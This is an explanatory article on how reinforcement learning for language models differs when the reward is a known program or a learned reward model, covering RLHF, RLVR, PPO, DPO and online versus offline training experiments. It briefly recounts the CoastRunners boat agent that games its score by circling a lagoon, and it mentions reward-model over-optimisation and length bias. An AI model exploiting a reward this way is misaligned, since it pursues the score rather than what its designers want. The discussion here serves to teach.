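# Reinforcement learning with a known reward and with a reward learned from data: what changes in the policy-optimisation loop

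## The reinforcement learning loop and the two sources of its reward

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by trial and error. The system acts, its behaviour gets a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers scaled up the modern versions on video games and simulated robots. Since the early 2020s, these methods have also become a routine stage in training large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding tools.

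The reward is a number, and for some tasks a programmer can write the rule that computes it before training begins. The rule might return the score of an arcade game or check whether the last line of a solution matches the answer key. A reward computed this way is a *known reward*. For other tasks, nobody knows how to write the rule. No short program measures whether a reply is helpful, for example, although people can usually tell which of two replies they prefer. Developers then collect these judgements, fit a model that predicts them (a *reward model*), and use its output as a *learned reward*.

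Most of the policy-optimisation loop works the same way whether the reward is known or learned. But a learned reward comes from a dataset, and the policy keeps changing after that dataset is complete. Most of the differences between the two kinds of training follow from this.

### The loop

The system being trained is the *policy*, written $\pi$. In each situation, or state $s$, it assigns a probability to every available action $a$, and the training program draws an action from that distribution. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as the simplest example. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the target is 70°F. At first the policy switches the heater almost at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, actions that bring more reward become more probable,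 and the policy learns to heat the room when it is cold.

One run from start to finish is a *trajectory*, $\tau$: a first state, an action, the state that follows, another action, and so on for $T$ steps. Its probability is a product of three kinds of factor:

$$p_\pi(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\times\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\,q(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\times\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\,q(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\times\cdots$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $q$ describes how the world responds to an action. Training changes only the factors written with $\pi$. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its return, and the quantity that training tries to raise is the average of this sum, the *expected return*:

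$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is short for $r(s_t,a_t)$, the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. The subscript $\tau\sim p_\pi$ means that the average is over trajectories generated by the policy itself, so every change to the policy also changes what is being averaged over, even when the reward function stays the same.

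An update then makes the actions in a batch's higher-scoring trajectories more probable and those in its lower-scoring trajectories less probable. Policy-gradient methods, the usual choice for neural networks, do this by changing the network's parameters in small steps. The new policy generates another batch, and the loop repeats.

For language models the picture shrinks. The state is a prompt $x$, the action is an entire response $y$, and the episode ends there, because in the standard set-up the response has no influence on which prompt comes next. One score covers the whole response, and there is nothing to discount. Researchers call a one-step problem like this a bandit problem. The expected return becomes

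$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the collection of prompts. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy gets a certain problem right in 3 samples out of 10, its expected return on that problem is 0.3. Some authors slice the same process more finely. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, and the state as the text so far. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, both descriptions give the same expected return.

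Another difference is that the thermostat's policy begins at random, while a language model's policy begins as a network that already writes fluent text. Developers want to keep most of what this network can do. They call it the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure how far the policy drifts from it.

### Three things that "known" can mean

The formula for $J$ does not specify where $r$ comes from. In traditional reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward along with each observation. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead assumed a person who can compare two short pieces of behaviour.

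Calling a reward "known" suggests three properties, but a reward can have some of them without the others. A reward is *computable* if it returns a number for anything the policy might produce. It is *fixed* if the same behaviour earns the same number throughout training. It is *faithful* if it agrees with the *true reward*, which measures what the designers want.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a reward that is computable and fixed but unfaithful. Its example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. Although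 it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) attributed the failure to reward shaping, which gives small rewards on the way to a goal to make the goal easier to learn. These rewards can change which policy is optimal, and here they did. If that diagnosis is right, poor training did not cause the boat to circle, since a stronger optimiser would have reached the lagoon sooner. More data about the score would not have helped either, because the researchers already had the full scoring rule.

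Answer checkers do better, within limits. In *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of openly documented language models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) scored solutions to grade-school maths problems by extracting the final number and comparing it with the answer key. This reward is faithful to the aim of getting the right answer but ignores the working. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even where checking is easy, someone still has to decide what to reward and how much; a developer may care about style, consistency or length as well as correctness. The Tülu 3 team chose reward values that the maths problems did not determine: 10 points for a correct answer, a figure taken from pilot runs and not tuned further, and −10 for any response that hit the length limit before finishing.

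A program that performs such a check gives the same output the same score every time and uses almost no compute, and a developer can read it to see what it rewards. However, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, "verifiable rewards require a verifiable task", and open-ended helpfulness mostly is not verifiable.

A learned reward differs from a known one on the three properties, but less than its name suggests. It is computable everywhere because the reward model is a neural network that returns a number for any text. It is also fixed if the developers freeze the model before reinforcement learning starts. For the optimiser, it is then the same sort of object as a game score. Christiano and colleagues instead kept refitting their reward model to new comparisons while the policy trained, and chose policy-gradient methods partly because those cope better with a changing reward.

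The reasons for believing that a reward is faithful depend on its source. People can examine the rule behind a game score and argue about it. The evidence for a reward model is a set of human judgements of particular responses, so it supports the model's scores only on similar responses. The network also scores responses unlike any that people compared, but its output doesn't show that these scores are guesses.

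### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips instead of scoring them because they found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people prefer. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and typically answered in three to five seconds.

Turning a pile of such answers into a reward function takes a statistical assumption. Almost everyone uses the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i>0$, and the chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength:

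$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number, so one writes $p_i=e^{r_i}$ and lets $r_i$ be the reward. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that passes through one half when the two rewards are equal. Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap in Elo points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. When the items are clips of behaviour and not whole responses, $r_i$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip.

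Fitting means choosing the network's parameters $\phi$ so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. This is the cross-entropy loss, the standard penalty in classification problems. It is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice the person made, and large when it gave a low one.

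Suppose a reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$, so the model predicts that a labeller will pick A about 73 times in 100. The loss is $-\ln 0.73\approx0.31$ if the labeller picks A and $-\ln 0.27\approx1.31$ if the labeller picks B. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap has size 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the less likely label produces a correction to the scores nearly three times as large.

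If 100 labellers judge this same pair and split 73 to 27, the average loss is lowest when the gap equals $\ln(73/27)\approx0.99$, almost exactly the model's existing gap. A gap of one point corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. If all 100 had chosen A, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, so no finite gap would minimise it. Lambert reports that developers usually make only one pass over the comparison data to avoid overfitting.

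The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would have given the same predictions and the same loss. The data therefore don't determine where zero is, and because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. With an answer checker, 10 points mean a correct answer on every prompt. In practice developers set the zero point of a learned reward by hand. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) shifted the scores so that responses written by their labellers averaged zero.

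The model also predicts that the chance of a "wrong" choice approaches zero as the reward gap grows, but people sometimes misclick however large the gap is. To allow for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the person answers at random 10 percent of the time, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95 percent. They counted ties as half a vote for each side and left out pairs that the person could not compare.

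Fitting the reward model is ordinary supervised learning. Each input is a pair of responses, the label records which one people preferred, and the network learns to predict the label. The network is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Fitting it does not update any policy, even when a policy is trained alongside it, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues. Policies contribute to the fit only by generating the responses that people compared.

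The usual test of a reward model also comes from supervised learning and measures accuracy on examples held out from the fit. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, fitted reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6 percent of the time, against 72.4 percent for the labellers whose data they had trained on. The labellers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, so if the figures are comparable, the reward models predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would have. The test measures accuracy only on the sort of responses in the dataset.

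### The two training sequences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes this fit the second of three stages, and InstructGPT is the standard example. First, about 40 contractors hired by OpenAI wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called *supervised fine-tuning*. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, and OpenAI fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to the resulting comparisons. Third, OpenAI ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy produced a response, the reward model scored it, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each step) updated the policy.

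The last step needs a reward model because its samples have no labels, and asking a person to score every sample would cost far too much. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the fitted reward model scored the rest.

The objective in that last step has a second term:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

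*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is estimated by sampling responses from the current policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under that policy and its probability under the reference policy. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)\approx0.37$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally gives a different number. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference policy. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model.

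Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps this objective and replaces the reward model with a program. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) writes this program as a function that returns 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, in place of the learned score $r_\phi(x,y)$. Tülu 3's training starts with supervised fine-tuning, as InstructGPT's did. It then uses preference comparisons to adjust the policy directly through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, and finishes with RLVR.

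| | InstructGPT (RLHF) | Tülu 3 (RLVR as the last stage) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning, then fitting a reward model | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on comparisons |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | About 31,000, without labels | 29,946, each with an answer or a checkable constraint |
| Reward | Output of the reward model | 10 if the check passes, otherwise 0 |
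| Algorithm | PPO | PPO |
| Starting policy | The supervised model | The DPO model |

About half of the Tülu 3 prompts were maths problems. The rest were instructions with constraints that a short program can test, and each type of constraint had its own checking function. Every prompt therefore had to come with something to check against, whereas InstructGPT's last step needed only the prompts. PPO relies on a second network that estimates how much reward to expect. Lambert and colleagues got their best results on grade-school maths when they initialised this network from a reward model, so preference data still contributed indirectly.

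RLHF in this form goes back to 2017 work on Atari games and simulated robots. In that work, about an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody had a reward function for. Later teams applied RLHF to summarising text, and Ouyang and colleagues extended it to general instructions. The name RLVR dates from the 2024 Tülu 3 report, but the idea is older. The report credits earlier work that trained models on the results of running their code or on the correctness of their maths answers.

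Developers now commonly use both kinds of reward. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose published recipe other developers have followed closely, was trained in a long stage of RLVR on reasoning problems and later in a mixed stage that used verifiable rewards for reasoning and reward models for general preferences. Mixing the two raises a small problem of scale, because a checker returns 0 or 1 while a reward model's scores can range much more widely. When Yin and colleagues used both in a single run, they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's scale.

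Some recent rewards fit neither description neatly. A developer can write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for a good response, and have a language model judge the response against each one. A formula then combines the verdicts into one number. People fix the criteria in advance, as with a known reward, but the verdicts come from a trained model, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that this approach depends strongly on the judge's quality.

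## Fixed datasets and data generated by the policy

Supervised fine-tuning trains on examples from a fixed dataset, while reinforcement learning trains on responses generated by the policy, whether a program or a reward model scores them. The two methods are otherwise similar. Both raise and lower the log-probabilities of responses, and a developer can run both on the same network with the same optimiser.

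### The two gradients

In supervised fine-tuning, a dataset $\mathcal D_{\text{SFT}}$ holds prompts paired with responses worth imitating, and training increases the average log-probability of those responses. Each update moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

With a fixed dataset, the parameters appear only inside the logarithm. The examples stay the same when the policy changes, so a developer can shuffle them and go through them several times.

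For reinforcement learning, take a single prompt and write the expected return as a sum over responses:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Here the parameters decide how much weight each response gets. Differentiating gives $\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which runs over every response the policy could write. Nobody can list them all, and in this form the sum is not an average that samples could estimate. A small identity solves the problem. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, one can replace $\nabla\pi$ with $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$:

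$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The training program can now draw $N$ responses from the policy, score each one, and average the results. This is the REINFORCE estimator, the basis of most policy-gradient methods. It has the same $\nabla\log\pi$ term as the supervised update, but the responses come from the current policy and each one is weighted by its reward.

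The derivation does not differentiate the reward, so it holds for both a program and a reward model, as long as the reward function does not depend on $\theta$. It also holds for tasks with many steps. The logarithm turns a trajectory's probability into a sum, and the terms for the environment's responses have zero gradient because they do not contain $\theta$.

Because probabilities sum to 1, the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the policy's own samples is zero, so subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected gradient. Subtracting roughly the average reward makes the estimate less noisy. The difference, called the *advantage*, measures how much better a response did than expected.

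### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. A checker returns 1 for A and 0 for the others. The network produces one number per answer, called a *logit*, and turns the logits $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.

The derivative of $\log p_A$ is $1-p_A$ with respect to A's own logit and $-p_j$ with respect to each other logit. A supervised update towards A therefore has the gradient $(0.40,\,-0.39,\,-0.01)$. In reinforcement learning only samples of A earn any reward, and they make up 60 percent of the draws. The expected policy gradient is

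$$0.60\times(0.40,\,-0.39,\,-0.01)=(0.24,\,-0.234,\,-0.006)$$

This is the supervised gradient multiplied by A's current probability. The relation holds for any reward of 0 or 1, because the expected return is then the probability of success $p$, and $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$.

The factor does little harm when A has a probability of 0.60 but matters a lot when A is rare. Suppose A and C swap probabilities, so that A has a probability of 0.01.

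| Probability of A | Supervised gradient on A's logit | Expected policy gradient on A's logit | Chance that 8 samples include A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 7.7% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | Almost 100% |

The supervised gradient is largest where the policy is most wrong. The policy gradient at that point is a hundred times smaller, and most batches provide even less. With eight samples per prompt, about 92 batches in 100 contain no A, so all their rewards are 0 and their estimated gradient is exactly zero. If the policy never produces A, reinforcement learning cannot learn that A is correct, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs only one copy of A in the dataset.

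*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves a more general version for a policy that can succeed, make an error, or give a fallback answer that earns partial reward. Under a mild condition, the size of the gradient is at most a constant times $1-p_o$, where $p_o$ is the probability of any one of these outcomes. A policy that is almost certain to fail therefore learns about as slowly as one that is almost certain to succeed. This is one good reason to run supervised fine-tuning first, since it makes decent responses common enough to appear in samples.

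A developer can also change the weighting by $p$. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, divide the summed gradient by the number of successful samples, where REINFORCE divides by the number of all samples. One success in eight then counts in full instead of for an eighth. As *ANCORA* (2026) notes, the expected update becomes the supervised gradient times $1-(1-p)^N$, the chance of at least one success. For the rare A with eight samples, this gives about 0.076 on A's logit instead of 0.0099. A batch with no successes still produces no update. Tajwar and colleagues report that on maths problems their method used extra test-time samples up to 20 times more efficiently than GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO is a common variant of PPO that computes each response's advantage against other responses to the same prompt.

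For real language models, the term "supervised gradient" needs qualifying because thousands of different texts may end in the right answer. Fine-tuning on a human-written solution makes that particular text more probable. By contrast, Tajwar and colleagues prove that the gradient of $\log p$, where $p$ is now the total probability of all correct texts, is the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the correct texts that the policy itself generates.

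### Reusing samples after an update

In the first version of the example, one step of size 1 along the expected policy gradient moves the probabilities from 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 to about 0.705, 0.285 and 0.009. After this single update, the stored batch still contains the answers in the old proportions, but the gradient formula requires an average weighted by the new probabilities.

Throwing them away would be expensive, because a language model writes its responses one token at a time. A correction lets the training program use them again. For any quantity $f$,

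$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\rho(y)\,f(y)\big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. The factor $\rho$ is the *importance ratio*. In the example it is about 1.18 for A, 0.73 for B and 0.92 for C, so an old sample of A counts for slightly more than one sample and an old sample of B for slightly less. The weighted share of A is $0.60\times1.18\approx0.705$, as it should be.

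The correction is exact on average, but it becomes noisier as the two policies diverge. If an answer's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.20, its ratio is 20. The answer appears in about one draw in a hundred but carries about a fifth of the total weight. The problem is much worse for long responses, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1 percent more probable, the product is about 145.

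PPO keeps a separate ratio $\rho_t$ for each token and limits how much a token can gain from moving. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. When a token has a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that the objective is flat, and the token contributes no gradient. For a token with a negative advantage, the same happens below 0.8. The minimum matters when a token has moved the wrong way. If the advantage is positive and the ratio has dropped to 0.7, the unclipped term is the smaller one, and its gradient still pushes the probability back up.

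The average reward in the example is 0.60. With that as the baseline, A has an advantage of 0.40, and B and C each have −0.60. After the step above, B's ratio of 0.73 is outside the clipping range, so stored samples of B stop contributing to the update. A's ratio of 1.18 is still inside the range, which leaves room for one more small increase in A's probability. Clipping doesn't strictly limit how far the policy moves, because all tokens share the same network parameters and an update driven by one token can change the probability of another.

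In practice, developers reuse samples sparingly. Yin and colleagues drew 1,024 responses at a time and went through them once, in four mini-batches of 256, so the samples were fresh for the first update and three updates old by the last. A supervised dataset needs no correction for the age of its samples.

### A dataset that stays put and one that moves

RLVR and RLHF both train on responses sampled from the current policy, and these become outdated as the policy is updated. RLHF also has a second dataset, the labelled comparisons used to train its reward model. These comparisons stay fixed during policy updates unless the developers pay for new labels.

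Suppose developers draw 1,000 pairs from the starting policy in the three-answer example and ask people to compare them. On average, 468 pairs compare A with B, about 20 compare C with A or B, and the rest contain the same answer twice. The reward model's score for C is therefore based on only about 20 judgements. If that score is the highest, reinforcement learning will make C common, and most of the policy's data will then be rewarded using the score based on the fewest judgements. A checker would not have this problem, because it applies the same rule to all three answers.

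The source of the data and the source of the reward are therefore separate choices, and all four combinations are in use.

| | Known reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed dataset** | Fine-tuning on answers that passed a checker | DPO on fixed preference pairs |
| **Policy-generated data** | RLVR | RLHF |

For the top-left cell, a developer samples many answers from the policy, keeps the correct ones and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them. The first update points in the same direction as Tajwar and colleagues' update, since it averages $\nabla\log\pi$ over the policy's own successes. Later updates still use the original answers, even though the policy has changed.

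Training recipes often use methods from several cells in turn. Lambert describes how DeepSeek, towards the end of R1's long RLVR stage, sampled answers from the model and filtered them into a dataset of about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. DeepSeek then fine-tuned on this fixed dataset before the last round of reinforcement learning. The distinction between the rows is also not sharp, since someone who runs DPO on a file of pairs, generates a new file with the resulting model and repeats this often enough is doing something close to reinforcement learning.

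DPO belongs in the right-hand column even though it has no separate reward model, because its policy implicitly defines a reward. With a KL penalty in the objective, the reward can be written in terms of the optimal policy and the reference policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

### From the KL penalty to DPO

Written out for one prompt, the RLHF objective is

$$\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

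The policy that maximises this has a closed form. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

If one puts this expression for $r$ into the objective, the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel and what remains is

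$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

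In the first version of the example, the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. At $\beta=1$ the reward multiplies A's weight by $e\approx2.72$, and the optimal probabilities are about 0.803, 0.192 and 0.005. At $\beta=0.2$ the multiplier is $e^5\approx148$, and A's share rises to 99.6 percent. B and C have equal rewards, so their ratio stays at 39 to 1 at every $\beta$. If A starts at 0.01 instead, its optimal share is 2.7 percent at $\beta=1$ and 60 percent at $\beta=0.2$. A response with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward. All of this holds for any reward function, known or learned.

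One cannot simply compute $\pi^*$ for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses. DPO avoids the sum. In the Bradley–Terry model only the reward difference counts, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for both responses to a prompt, cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and putting the result into the reward model's loss gives

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

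averaged over the fixed pairs. This is the same classification loss as before, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward model's score. Fitting it trains a reward model and a policy at once, without any sampling. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, show that several related methods follow from the same substitution with a different loss function in place of $-\log\sigma$.

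In theory, DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy if the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices, the comparisons cover the possible responses, and training finds the exact optimum. The second condition is false for language models, and the DPO loss shows what can go wrong. With $\beta=0.1$, if training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. It falls by the same amount if training halves the probability of the preferred response and reduces that of the rejected one to an eighth of its original value. In the second case the policy produces both responses less often, and the loss for this pair does not determine which responses replace them.

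Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that the log-probabilities of preferred responses fell during training in every type of run, and fell most when training used fixed pairs. Rafailov and colleagues point out that some of this is expected, because developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first. The average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses is then approximately $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which becomes more negative as the policy moves away from the reference in any direction. In their experiments, quality at first improved while these probabilities fell, and only later declined.

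### Experiments that change only the data

An experiment that measures the effect of policy-generated data has to hold the algorithm constant. Comparing DPO with PPO would not do this, because they differ in their loss functions as well as their data. DPO can train on either a fixed dataset (*offline*) or fresh samples (*online*). In online DPO, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model or checker labels them, and the DPO loss uses the resulting preference pair.

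Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this approach with IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. They started with human comparisons for four tasks: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They fitted a preference model with 11 billion parameters to these comparisons and used it in place of human judgement. Such a model, often called a *gold reward model*, makes it possible to measure the true reward in an experiment. They relabelled all the pairs with this model and trained the offline policies directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online runs, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same relabelled pairs and used it to label the policy's samples.

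The team compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting point, so that neither method could score higher just by moving further from it. Online training reached higher peak performance than offline training on all four tasks, with larger differences for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. The offline runs had the advantage of being tuned over learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while the online runs all used a single setting.

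*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares offline and online training with both a known and a learned reward. The experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and varied how often the copy that writes the responses received the latest parameters. In offline training, the copy received them only once, before the first update, so all responses came from the starting model. In online training, it received them after every update, and in *semi-online* training after every 5, 10 or 100 updates. The known reward was an answer checker on competition-style maths problems. The learned reward was a published 8-billion-parameter reward model, applied to real user prompts. GPT-4o judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks shown here.

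| Training | MATH500 accuracy, % (trained with the checker) | AlpacaEval win rate, % (trained with the reward model) | Arena-Hard score (trained with the reward model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online training beat offline training with both kinds of reward. On the maths benchmark, online DPO scored 5 points higher than offline DPO, with standard errors of under 2 points. The chat results need a little more caution because responses grew longer during online and semi-online training, probably because the reward model scores longer responses higher. The AlpacaEval figures correct for length, but a language model judged the responses. All the runs also started from the same model.

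The choice of algorithm mattered much less than the source of the data, since DPO and GRPO performed similarly once both trained online. Earlier results collected in *Humanline* (2025) are consistent with this. Online DPO closed most of the gap between offline DPO and PPO, and a version of PPO trained on static data performed about as well as offline DPO.

The samples also don't have to come from the very latest policy. Semi-online DPO, which gave the generating model new parameters every 100 updates, scored 58.9 percent on MATH500, as good as fully online training. The same interval made training unstable with the reward model, where 32 updates already amounted to a full pass over the prompts. Tang and colleagues saw a similar tolerance when they saved the data from an online run and shuffled its order. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavier shuffling made the results much worse. This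 tolerance lets engineers generate the responses for a whole interval in parallel while training continues.

### Why fresh samples help when the reward is learned

With a checker, online training helps because every newly checked answer adds a fact that the dataset did not contain. The chat runs of Lanchantin and colleagues have a similar explanation, since both modes got their labels from the same finished reward model, but online training kept getting new ones.

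The results of Tang and colleagues are much harder to explain, because their online policies learned from a preference model trained on the same pairs used offline. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that fitting a reward model can only lose information from the comparisons, and that sampling from a policy cannot add any information about what people prefer. It proves that the online and offline routes end at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

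They then tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO as the optimiser in both modes. The reward model was trained from the same checkpoint and on the same comparisons as the offline policy. For online training, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and paired those with the highest and lowest reward-model scores. Online training still won by 10 to 12 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o.

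The fixed pairs may cover too few kinds of response. Tang and colleagues tested this by training offline on the fully shuffled data from their online runs, which contained every response the online policy had learned from. This improved results little on three of the four tasks but came close to the online result on the chat task. With a simpler loss that only imitates the better response of each pair, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Coverage therefore seems to explain part of the gap, and how much depends on the loss and the task.

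Low quality of the fixed responses is a weaker explanation. Tang and colleagues built a dataset from pairs written by their best online policies, and offline training on it barely improved the starting model. A dataset worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy, so it seems to matter more whether the responses resemble what the policy currently writes. The weakness of the DPO loss described above may explain this, since pairs that the policy would hardly ever write put little direct constraint on what it does write, whereas online pairs always concern its likely responses. Swamy and colleagues doubt that fresh samples have value in themselves, because the labels come from a model fitted to the old data and one could in principle compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling. They are right that fresh samples add no new information,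 but such samples might still make the existing information easier for an imperfect optimiser to use.

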